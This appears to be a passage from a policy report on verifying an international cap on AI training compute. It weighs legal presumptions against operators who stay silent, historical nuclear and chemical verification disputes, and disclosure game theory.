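Seychelles said that the captain was only crossing the zone and couldn't give notice because the ship's fax machine had broken, as the logbook recorded. France replied that the ship also had a radio-telephone and a satellite link. The frigate's crew had also found fishing lines in the water like the ship's own, and fresh blood in its fish-processing area. A French scientist testified that the water where the captain claimed to have fished was too deep for toothfish.

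ITLOS accepted that this testimony suggested some of the fish came from the French zone, but it found no adequate basis for assuming that all or even a substantial part of the catch did. It also had no clear indication of how long the ship had been in that zone. It held that the bond was unreasonable and reduced the total security to 18 million francs, half of which was the value of the fish France had already seized.

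The judgment is weaker authority than it may appear. ITLOS decided only on the terms of the ship's release and left guilt to the French courts. It didn't hold that countries may never presume illegal fishing from a failure to give notice. One of its judges, Thomas Mensah, criticised how it had dealt with the French court's assumption. Wolfrum, who also sat on the case, replies that the Tribunal couldn't decide whether a bond was reasonable without looking at the facts.

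Seychelles proposed a narrower presumption. It argued that the ship had been in the zone for 24 hours and could have caught at most four tonnes, which would put the maximum fine for illegal fishing at 2 million francs. ITLOS didn't adopt this figure, but the method would suit a compute treaty. A verifier could presume that an operator used its unexplained chip time for training, up to the maximum compute those chips could have performed in that time. It could then presume a breach only if that maximum was above the cap.

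American tax law has a presumption that works more like a rule for measuring value. Section 6038D of the US tax code requires many people with more than $50,000 in foreign financial assets to report them, with higher thresholds for some groups. Under subsection (e), if the tax authority finds that someone has such assets and that person doesn't provide enough information to show their value, the authority treats them as worth more than the threshold.

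The rule is easy to defend because the authority must first find the assets, and an honest taxpayer can usually rebut the presumption with a bank statement. The presumption also applies only to penalties for failing to report, so the authority doesn't have to presume that the taxpayer evaded tax. Those penalties start at $10,000, and taxpayers can avoid them by showing reasonable cause.

The equivalent for compute would be to presume that a run passed the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP if the operator refuses to provide evidence of its size. This would help a verifier who found a cluster of chips training a model but couldn't tell whether the run had reached the threshold. It wouldn't establish that the run broke the cap, which is a hundred times higher.

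The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which normally brings extra safety duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to this presumption or to the procedure for rebutting it.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated. Erben and colleagues point out that substantiating them may be difficult before training, when there is no model to test. The developer might have to rely on comparisons with existing models. Mistakes can be expensive, since the Commission has been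 able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute is known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. But a developer's failure to notify the Commission does not create a presumption that its model passed that threshold. If the Commission learns of an unreported model that presents systemic risks, it can classify the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative.

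The Act also favours developers in one respect, by presuming that those who follow official European technical standards comply with the duties the standards cover. A compute treaty could use a similar presumption for disputes over counting rules. If an operator applied the treaty body's published method correctly and got a total below the reporting threshold, a later disagreement about the method wouldn't count against the operator.

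### Limits from constitutional and human rights law

Courts have limited presumptions against individuals. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court reviewed a law that allowed a jury to presume that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it was illegally imported. The Court held that a presumption in criminal law is unconstitutional unless there is substantial assurance that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proven one. This presumption failed because many people who possessed marijuana did not know where it came from.

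In the invented example, a presumption would pass this test if it were right 66% of the time, but not if it were right 16% of the time. But nobody could have substantial assurance of either figure without data on how often honest operators fail to declare. The case also suggests being especially careful about presuming what someone knew or intended, which would affect the rules on deliberate omission and prohibited purpose.

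The European Court of Human Rights was more permissive in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku had collected a trunk at a Paris airport that contained 10 kg of cannabis, and said he had been expecting a parcel of food. French customs law presumed that anyone possessing smuggled goods was responsible for them. The Court accepted this presumption, but held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. It found no violation because the French courts had examined the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically.

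By that standard, the draft by Scher and colleagues has a serious defect, because it includes no stated way to rebut its assumption about superintelligence. A clause allowing the operator to present contrary evidence would fix much of the problem.

Penalties can have the same effect as a presumption. Travellers leaving the United States with more than $10,000 in cash must report it. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave with $357,144 without doing so. The money was legal, and so was taking it abroad, but the government wanted to confiscate all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that confiscating all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence, and therefore an unconstitutional fine.

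A compute treaty that took away all of an operator's chips for a missing declaration would raise the same objection, because the operator would receive a punishment suited to a breach of the cap although nobody had proved one. As written, the French fishing law avoided this problem by setting a much smaller fine for failing to give notice, but the court's presumption later removed most of the difference in punishment.

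These three judgments protect people and companies, and a state accused under a treaty can't invoke them directly. But governments would have to enforce the cap through their own laws, and an operator prosecuted at home could rely on whatever rights those laws give it.

### Should the presumption be strict?

The best argument for a strict presumption is that the operator controls the evidence. It knows how large its run was, while the verifier may have only a power reading and a satellite image. The operator could also have avoided the problem by filing a declaration, even if it was unsure whether the run would reach the threshold.

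The other argument is that missing a breach could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Under the rule for weighing errors discussed earlier, a 16% probability of a breach justifies action if failing to act against a guilty operator would do more than about five times as much harm as acting against an innocent one. That could easily be true for a step such as pausing the run.

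However, this is a reason to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't make the breach more likely to have happened. The treaty body can pause a run or inspect a data centre because there is a 16% chance that something is wrong, without declaring the operator guilty. That declaration would be false in five cases out of six and could be used to justify much harsher measures.

The first argument also doesn't apply equally to everyone. The accused party in a treaty dispute is a state, but the records may belong to a private company that rented its chips from another company. If the operator has disappeared or destroyed its logs, its government may know little more than the accuser. A presumption against the state would then punish it for failing to produce evidence it never had. Seychelles was in a similar position with the *Monte Confurco*, since it had licensed the ship but had to rely on the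 captain's account of where it had fished.

Under the MIRI draft, an operator that files a precautionary declaration may also have to wait for permission it doesn't need. A mistaken presumption can do enormous damage, as it did when governments took gaps in Iraq's weapons records as a sign of hidden weapons before the 2003 invasion.

Presuming that the run broke the cap is therefore hard to justify from the missing declaration alone. It becomes reasonable when the verifier has independent evidence of a large run, the chips could have done enough computation to exceed the cap, and the operator has had a fair chance to produce its records but hasn't. Suppose that 5% of runs under the cap go undeclared, which puts the probability of a breach at 28%. Readings ten times as likely to come from a run over the cap raise that probability to 79%. If the operator then refuses to show its logs, and guilty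 operators refuse three times as often as innocent ones, the probability rises to 92%, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent.

The treaty body could also measure how often operators fail to declare reportable runs under the cap by having inspectors check a random sample of monitored facilities. The sample would leave out hidden facilities, but it would show how often ordinary operators make mistakes. Until those figures exist, a treaty could limit its automatic presumption to the reporting threshold, as the American tax rule does, and require evidence of a run's size before anyone presumes that it broke the cap.

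## What happened when earlier treaties compared declarations with evidence?

No state has yet disputed a declared training run under a treaty, but governments have argued for decades over the size of nuclear explosions and over declared stocks of plutonium, uranium and chemical bombs. Four of these disputes show what can happen when a state's account doesn't match the evidence. The one most like a dispute over a compute cap was about underground nuclear tests.

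### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before the defence secretary insisted on at least 150 (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it in the meantime, so the Soviet Union was in effect declaring that none of its tests exceeded 150 kilotons.

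American seismologists checked this claim by measuring how strongly each explosion shook the ground. They averaged readings from stations around the world into a magnitude, and worked out the yield from a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

They had derived A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and the bias correction is meant to account for the difference. The problem was known well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

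When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure not to underestimate Soviet tests.

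Applying only half of the correction for a site's rock can leave a large error. If the rock made yields look 3.75 times too large, as it did for Longshot, a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 560 kilotons. The correction applies to the logarithm of the yield, so half of it would divide that estimate by the square root of 3.75, leaving about 290 kilotons.

From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found little support for the charge. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Because the estimates are uncertain, a country that tests at exactly the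 limit will appear to exceed it about half the time. All the estimates were within the range expected if both countries had kept to the limit.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues instead that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and so made tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. A verifier that changes its formula after seeing the results does invite that suspicion, but Longshot had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987) also concluded, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, that neglecting geology had led to false claims of Soviet cheating.

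### Random error and cheating

American officials also treated random error as an opportunity for the Soviet Union to cheat. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600.

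Each further test makes a cheat more likely to be caught. With the same margin of error, a single 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of giving a reading at or below 150 kilotons. If a state ran five such tests, there would be only about 1 chance in 2,600 that all five readings would be that low.

The verifier can also reduce random error by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). For example, combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. van der Vink and Paine say that American officials kept quoting a factor of two because they never formally adopted the combined estimates.

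None of this removes an error that shifts every estimate in the same direction, as the wrong bias correction did. A wrong assumption about utilisation would also shift every compute estimate in one direction, and could make an honest operator appear to cheat repeatedly.

The best remedy for such an error is calibration, which means measuring an event whose true size is known. The treaty's original protocol required each country to disclose the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct test area. But this requirement depended on ratification, and some senators wouldn't ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988. Even then, as the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out, the treaty provided no independent check on the yields each side disclosed.

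President Reagan wanted a new method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said this method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, while the Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well at a calibrated site.

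In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch an American test being measured with CORRTEX. The CORRTEX measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. The department was probably right, but the United States had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

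### A reporting tier for explosions

In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that based each side's right to check the other's tests on their planned size, starting well below the cap. Each side had to notify the other of its tests in advance. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. If it was above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the explosion with a cable in the ground and use seismic stations inside the testing country. These thresholds were about a quarter and a third of the cap, whereas the compute drafts that have a reporting tier start it at a hundredth.

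A state that wanted to exceed 150 kilotons without a cable near its bomb would have had to announce less than a third of the true yield. For example, it might announce 50 kilotons and set off 160. With distant seismic stations accurate to a factor of two and an allowed false rejection rate of 5%, the other side would have about a 95% chance of being able to reject the announced figure, but only about a 7% chance of proving that the test broke the cap.

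The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, a month after the Senate approved the treaty, so no dispute over a Soviet test arose under the new protocol. The accusations had already softened. In February the Bush administration had reported only that "past evidence suggested" Soviet tests over the limit.

Both sides had also agreed from the start to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because nobody can predict the exact yield of a bomb. A compute treaty could include a similar allowance for runs that narrowly overshoot the cap, as long as it specified the margin in FLOP.

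Better measurement might not have ended the dispute much sooner. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real disagreement was whether the United States should stop testing altogether. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it couldn't verify a total ban, so discussing it used up time. Van der Vink and Paine favoured such a ban, but the official had worked for the administration they were criticising.

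### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in the spring of 1990.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where workers had handled the plutonium, and laboratories analysed the samples. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

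The laboratories also compared the plutonium with traces of plutonium in the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same mixture of isotopes, but they didn't. When Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, briefed the Security Council in April 1993, he likened the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that didn't match, which meant that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993).

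The analysis couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. According to Albright, inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have processed more fuel from a small research reactor than it admitted, which would add at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have removed much more fuel from its larger reactor and separated several kilograms. Albright estimated from the inspections and intelligence reports that North Korea could have 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount.

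North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor had irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

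The IAEA then looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites near the plant. Somebody had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a building whose lower storey was hidden behind banks of soil. IAEA officials had visited that building in September 1992, before they knew about the lower storey, and had seen only military equipment.

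North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. It said both were military and objected to the use of another country's intelligence. On February 9, 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, a procedure for cases where ordinary inspections and the state's explanations aren't enough. A month later, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from having nuclear weapons.

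On April 1 the IAEA's governing board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by denying inspectors the access they needed, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It didn't find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or built a bomb. The agreement allowed the board to report to the Security Council that the agency couldn't verify this, so the board could act on the uncertainty without deciding what had caused it.

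The following year North Korea made the uncertainty much harder to resolve. The fuel still in its larger reactor could have shown how long each rod had been inside. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions, but North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly and haphazardly that no one could tell where each rod had been.

Under an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and was promised two new reactors. Inspectors would not get access to the suspected waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, concludes that the United States had in effect decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as it made no more.

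The IAEA never verified the inventory. Its *Report by the Director General*, issued about ten years after the declaration, stated that the agency still couldn't verify it. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, quotes the agency as saying in 2022 that it had not had access to any site in North Korea since April 2009. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but it had separated more plutonium by then, so the test doesn't show how much it had in 1992.

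### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared the nuclear material it held at the end of that September. The IAEA's *The Agency's Verification Activities in South Africa* notes that its member states had asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. This was difficult because South Africa had already been enriching uranium for years, and inspectors had to work out from old evidence how much it should have produced.

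Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The uranium-235 that goes into a plant has to come out, either in the product or in the depleted uranium left over. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in September 1992 in the balance between the uranium-235 entering and leaving two South African plants.

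A small error in measuring the depleted uranium left after enrichment can produce a large discrepancy. In a hypothetical example, a plant enriches 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. The plant declares 300 kg of product that is 90% uranium-235, which accounts for 270 kg. The other 441 kg should be in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.44%. If samples average 0.40% instead, about 42 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points could suggest that the state has hidden enough material for one.

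According to the IAEA's 1992 report, South Africa opened every facility and location that inspectors asked to visit, including closed plants, and offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. The inspectors said this wasn't enough, and South Africa agreed to do more. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the agency spent months comparing old operating and accounting records with measurements of the nuclear material.

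In recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former IAEA staff say that the South Africans had kept 15 years of operating records, contrary to their own rules. They say the agency could not have judged whether the declaration was complete without these records. Because someone could have forged them, the agency gave samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which all confirmed the dates.

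In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly run a programme to build seven nuclear bombs and had dismantled it before joining the treaty. South Africa hadn't mentioned the programme in its inventory. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team and extended its work to the programme. Later that year, it concluded that the pilot plant's output was consistent with the uranium South Africa had declared, given the uncertainty in such old data.

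In early 1993, South Africa might easily have looked more suspicious than North Korea, because it had admitted to building bombs, had left them out of its report, and had uranium accounts that didn't balance. But inspectors could go where they liked and check what they found against the plant's daily records. If staff had followed the rules and thrown those records away, an honest declaration might have remained in doubt permanently.

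### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

The UN Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and material usable in nuclear weapons. International inspectors would then destroy or remove them.

Iraq at first lied about its weapons programmes. According to a document held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, the IAEA's board condemned Iraq on July 18, 1991, for hiding a uranium enrichment programme and obstructing inspectors. That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons, with no inspectors present and no full records. It didn't admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt any Iraqi claim that came without proof.

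In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to comply. In Resolution 1441, it demanded a complete declaration within 30 days and warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach". Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December and said it had no banned weapons left.

Blix, who now led the UN's weapons inspectors, described one of the gaps to the Council on January 27, 2003. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, most of them during its war with Iran. An Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 bombs dropped. The other 6,500, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were unaccounted for.

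In February, Blix warned the Council against jumping to the conclusion that the weapons existed, although he couldn't rule out that they did. By then his inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and found no hidden stock, only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

The gap was very weak evidence of hidden weapons, because a state that had destroyed its weapons in secret would have a gap too. Suppose the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, and that hidden weapons would certainly leave a gap in the records while secret destruction would leave one 90% of the time. Finding a gap would then raise the probability of hidden weapons only from 50% to about 53%. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding a hidden stock, their failure to find one should then have reduced the probability to about 31%.

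Several governments drew the opposite conclusion. On February 5 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council satellite images of what he described as decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* says they were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close. According to Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, the United States had promised the inspectors incriminating information but failed to provide it, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information didn't exist.

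The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The Security Council's demand in 1991 was reasonable, since Iraq had the weapons and knew where they were. By 2002 Iraq had to prove that it no longer had them, but it had destroyed the best evidence along with the weapons. In the last weeks before the war, it was still digging up bomb fragments to show inspectors. Ifft accepts that inspectors should hesitate to certify that a state is complying, because they may have missed a site or interviewed the wrong people. But he warns that no dispute will ever end if governments take that principle to extremes.

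### Why did some disputes end and others not?

| Case | What the state declared | What others observed | Size of the gap | Who had to explain it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests | No test above 150 kilotons | Seismic signals that suggested larger tests | Up to about a factor of two in some estimates | Moscow in political terms, though much of the error was American | Better calibration, a new protocol and milder accusations |
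| North Korea | About 100 grams of plutonium from one operation | Signs of several operations | Grams or kilograms | North Korea | Finding of non-compliance; amount still unknown |
| South Africa | Inventory of uranium and other nuclear material | Uranium balances that didn't add up | Apparent discrepancies at two plants | South Africa, with the IAEA | Records and access resolved it |
| Iraq | No banned weapons left | Records that didn't match | 6,500 bombs, among other items | Iraq | Invasion; later searches found no stockpile |

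North Korea's declaration was useful to inspectors because it was specific. It claimed to have carried out one operation in one particular year, which a dated sample could contradict. If it had admitted only to "some past experiments", the americium would not have contradicted it. The Soviet claim to have stayed under 150 kilotons was harder to test because each explosion only had to be below a limit, not match a stated figure. A compute declaration that gives the number of chips, the start date and the number of training tokens would be easier to check than one that promises to stay under 10^24 FLOP.

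Access alone wasn't enough to settle a dispute. Iraq let inspectors into hundreds of sites in the final months before the war, but it had too few records to show what had happened to its old weapons. South Africa had the records and also gave inspectors access. North Korea provided few records and little access. In the Soviet case, the two governments had the necessary data but took twelve years to exchange it.

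States may also have cooperated partly because they had nothing to hide. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, while North Korea was probably protecting a programme that it meant to keep. Four cases can't show how well open records would work on a state with something to hide. It is also unsafe to infer guilt from suspicious behaviour, since Iraq behaved suspiciously for years after destroying its weapons.

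Political interest mattered in every case. Podvig and Woolf (2019) argue in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that resolving such disputes often depends more on whether both sides want to preserve the treaty than on technical evidence. One example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, so a satellite picture was enough to show a breach. The Soviet Union still insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

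Discrepancies between declarations and evidence were a poor indicator of cheating. The Soviet discrepancy came mostly from geology and Iraq's from lost or missing records, while South Africa's disappeared under closer study. The evidence against North Korea was stronger because several independent measurements contradicted its account and it had apparently disguised the places where inspectors could have checked. Even so, the measurements couldn't show whether the amount of plutonium in question was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

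### Computation leaves fewer traces

Much of the evidence in these disputes was physical. Seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, and producing it leaves large tanks of waste. The heat from a training run, however, soon dissipates, and a year later an ordinary chip holds no trace of which calculations it did.

After a training run, the model remains, as do any logs, bills and meter readings that people kept. The model alone may not show how large the run was. If an operator doubled the training data for a model declared at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would exceed a cap of 10^24, but the model file would be the same size. The model would probably get better test scores, but so would one trained on better data.

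Files are also easier to destroy and copy than uranium. An operator could delete a model and its logs in minutes. If it later admitted to an illegal run, it would be in much the same position as Iraq, because it couldn't prove that the model was gone. South Africa could at least show inspectors its uranium, but no inventory can show that nobody kept a second copy of a model. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to witness the deletion and keep the run's records, though a secret copy would still be possible.

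In other respects, computation is easier to account for than plutonium. North Korea could have had 100 times as much plutonium as it declared, whereas the number of chips in a facility limits the size of any hidden run there.

Calibration is also much easier for compute than for nuclear tests, where a country has to set off a bomb to calibrate a test site. A compute verifier could watch a thousand H100s train a model for an hour, which at 40% utilisation would use about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. It could then compare its power readings with the known size of the run, provided the operator ran its chips normally while the verifier was watching.

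The timing of the evidence matters more for compute than it did for plutonium. Inspectors in North Korea could detect work from three years earlier by wiping a surface. For a training run, somebody has to make the record while the chips are running and store it where the operator can't change it. If the treaty body collects evidence only after an accusation, it may find nothing to compare with the declaration.

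## Does counting silence against a party make it declare honestly?

Only the operator can make some of the records a verifier will later need, and it may prefer not to share them. A treaty could press operators to share by assuming the worst of any that stay silent. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when this kind of pressure produces honest disclosure, mostly using shops as their example. It works if the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose and the seller can't lie about it. Neither condition reliably holds for training runs, so a harsher rule on silence may lead some cheats to file a false declaration instead.

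### Why silence can give a party away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a shop that sells closed boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100, and the seller knows the number inside. The seller can print any true statement on the label but can't lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three". If the seller prints "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. Buyers pay only for the smallest number of apples consistent with the label, so the seller does best by printing the true number.

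Something similar could happen with training runs. Suppose a verifier knows that five facilities each completed one run, and that the sizes were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 × 10^23 FLOP, but not which facility did which. Each operator can prove its own figure with no effort or expense and wants its run to look small. If all five stay silent, the verifier's best guess for each is the average, 7 × 10^23. The three operators with smaller runs gain by proving their figures. That leaves two, with an average of 11.5 × 10^23, so the operator with the run of 8 × 10^23 proves its figure too. Everyone then knows that the last silent operator is the one that broke the cap of 10^24.

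In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that any missing data is bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

### How do training runs differ from boxes of apples?

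Milgrom's result fits training runs that the verifier already knows about, but it offers little help with hidden ones, because it assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Someone looking at a box of apples knows that it contains some number of them. But a verifier who has never heard of a data centre doesn't know that there is a run to ask about, and an operator hiding a run looks the same as one that trained nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies with enough chips for a reportable run declare nothing in a given month, and five of them are hiding one. Assuming that every silent company is hiding a run would mean wrongly accusing 995 of them.

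Grossman also assumes that anyone can check the seller's statements for free after the sale. Anyone can check a diamond's weight this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A declared FLOP figure is precise, like the diamond's weight, but hard to measure.

When quality is hard to check, Grossman suggests that a warranty can reveal it instead. Few buyers can judge how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so a seller with good cars can promise to pay for breakdowns. An operator could promise that its facility would use no more than a stated amount of electricity during the run, and accept a fixed penalty for going over. An operator planning a run twice the declared size would be reluctant to make that promise. The limit would need some slack, though, or honest operators whose chips worked inefficiently would have to pay the penalty.

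Evidence can be useful even if someone could fake it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models a law under which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Suppose that presenting full training logs cuts an operator's penalty by 5. If genuine logs cost 1 to produce and convincing forgeries cost 6, honest operators will present logs, and cheats won't because forging them costs more than it saves. Sanchirico even argues that evidence nobody could falsify is unlikely to be the best choice when it is available.

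A verifier also has limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. A verifier who has time to read only five of thirty days of logs should choose which days to read, because the operator would choose the five that look best.

Finally, the verifier has to know which way an operator wants to mislead it. Most operators near a cap want their runs to look small, but a start-up trying to impress investors may want its run to look large. A rival state won't necessarily reveal whatever the operator left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts examined whether competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the subject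 and about what each party wants, but that it is generally not enough if the decision maker isn't. A treaty body would probably gain more from hiring people who understand training runs than from hearing a rival state's arguments.

### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. In the game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then chose an action. Both players also reported their beliefs.

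Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts full disclosure. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

In the example with five facilities, a verifier who made the same mistake might go on assuming that every silent operator used 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The operator whose run used 8 × 10^23 FLOP would then have no reason to declare it, and the run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would pass as legal.

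Feedback is likely to be scarce under a treaty, because disputes will be rare and the truth may take years to come out. Officials who suspect a rival state may also behave very differently from volunteers in a laboratory. Before the Iraq war, several governments read far too much into missing records. A presumption written into the treaty would at least make the response to silence predictable. The experiment suggests that this matters, because senders acted on the response they expected. The presumption's accuracy would still depend on how often honest operators fail to declare.

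### What happens when the operator can lie?

In an example with invented figures, an operator would gain 10 arbitrary units from breaking the cap. The operator can obey the cap, break it and declare nothing, or break it and file a false declaration. The verifier catches 30% of silent breaches and 20% of false declarations, and the operator keeps its gain either way.

| Choice | Penalty if caught | Expected result | Penalty with a presumption | Expected result with a presumption |
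|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the cap | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Break it silently | 20 | 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +4 | 40 | 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2 |
| Break it and declare falsely | 40 | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = +2 | 40 | +2 |

Silence is the operator's best choice until the treaty adopts a presumption that undeclared runs broke the cap, which raises the penalty for silence to 40. Silence then has a negative expected payoff, but the operator still breaks the cap, because a false declaration has an expected payoff of +2. To make false declarations unprofitable too, the treaty would need a penalty above 50 for them, or a verifier that caught more than 25% of them.

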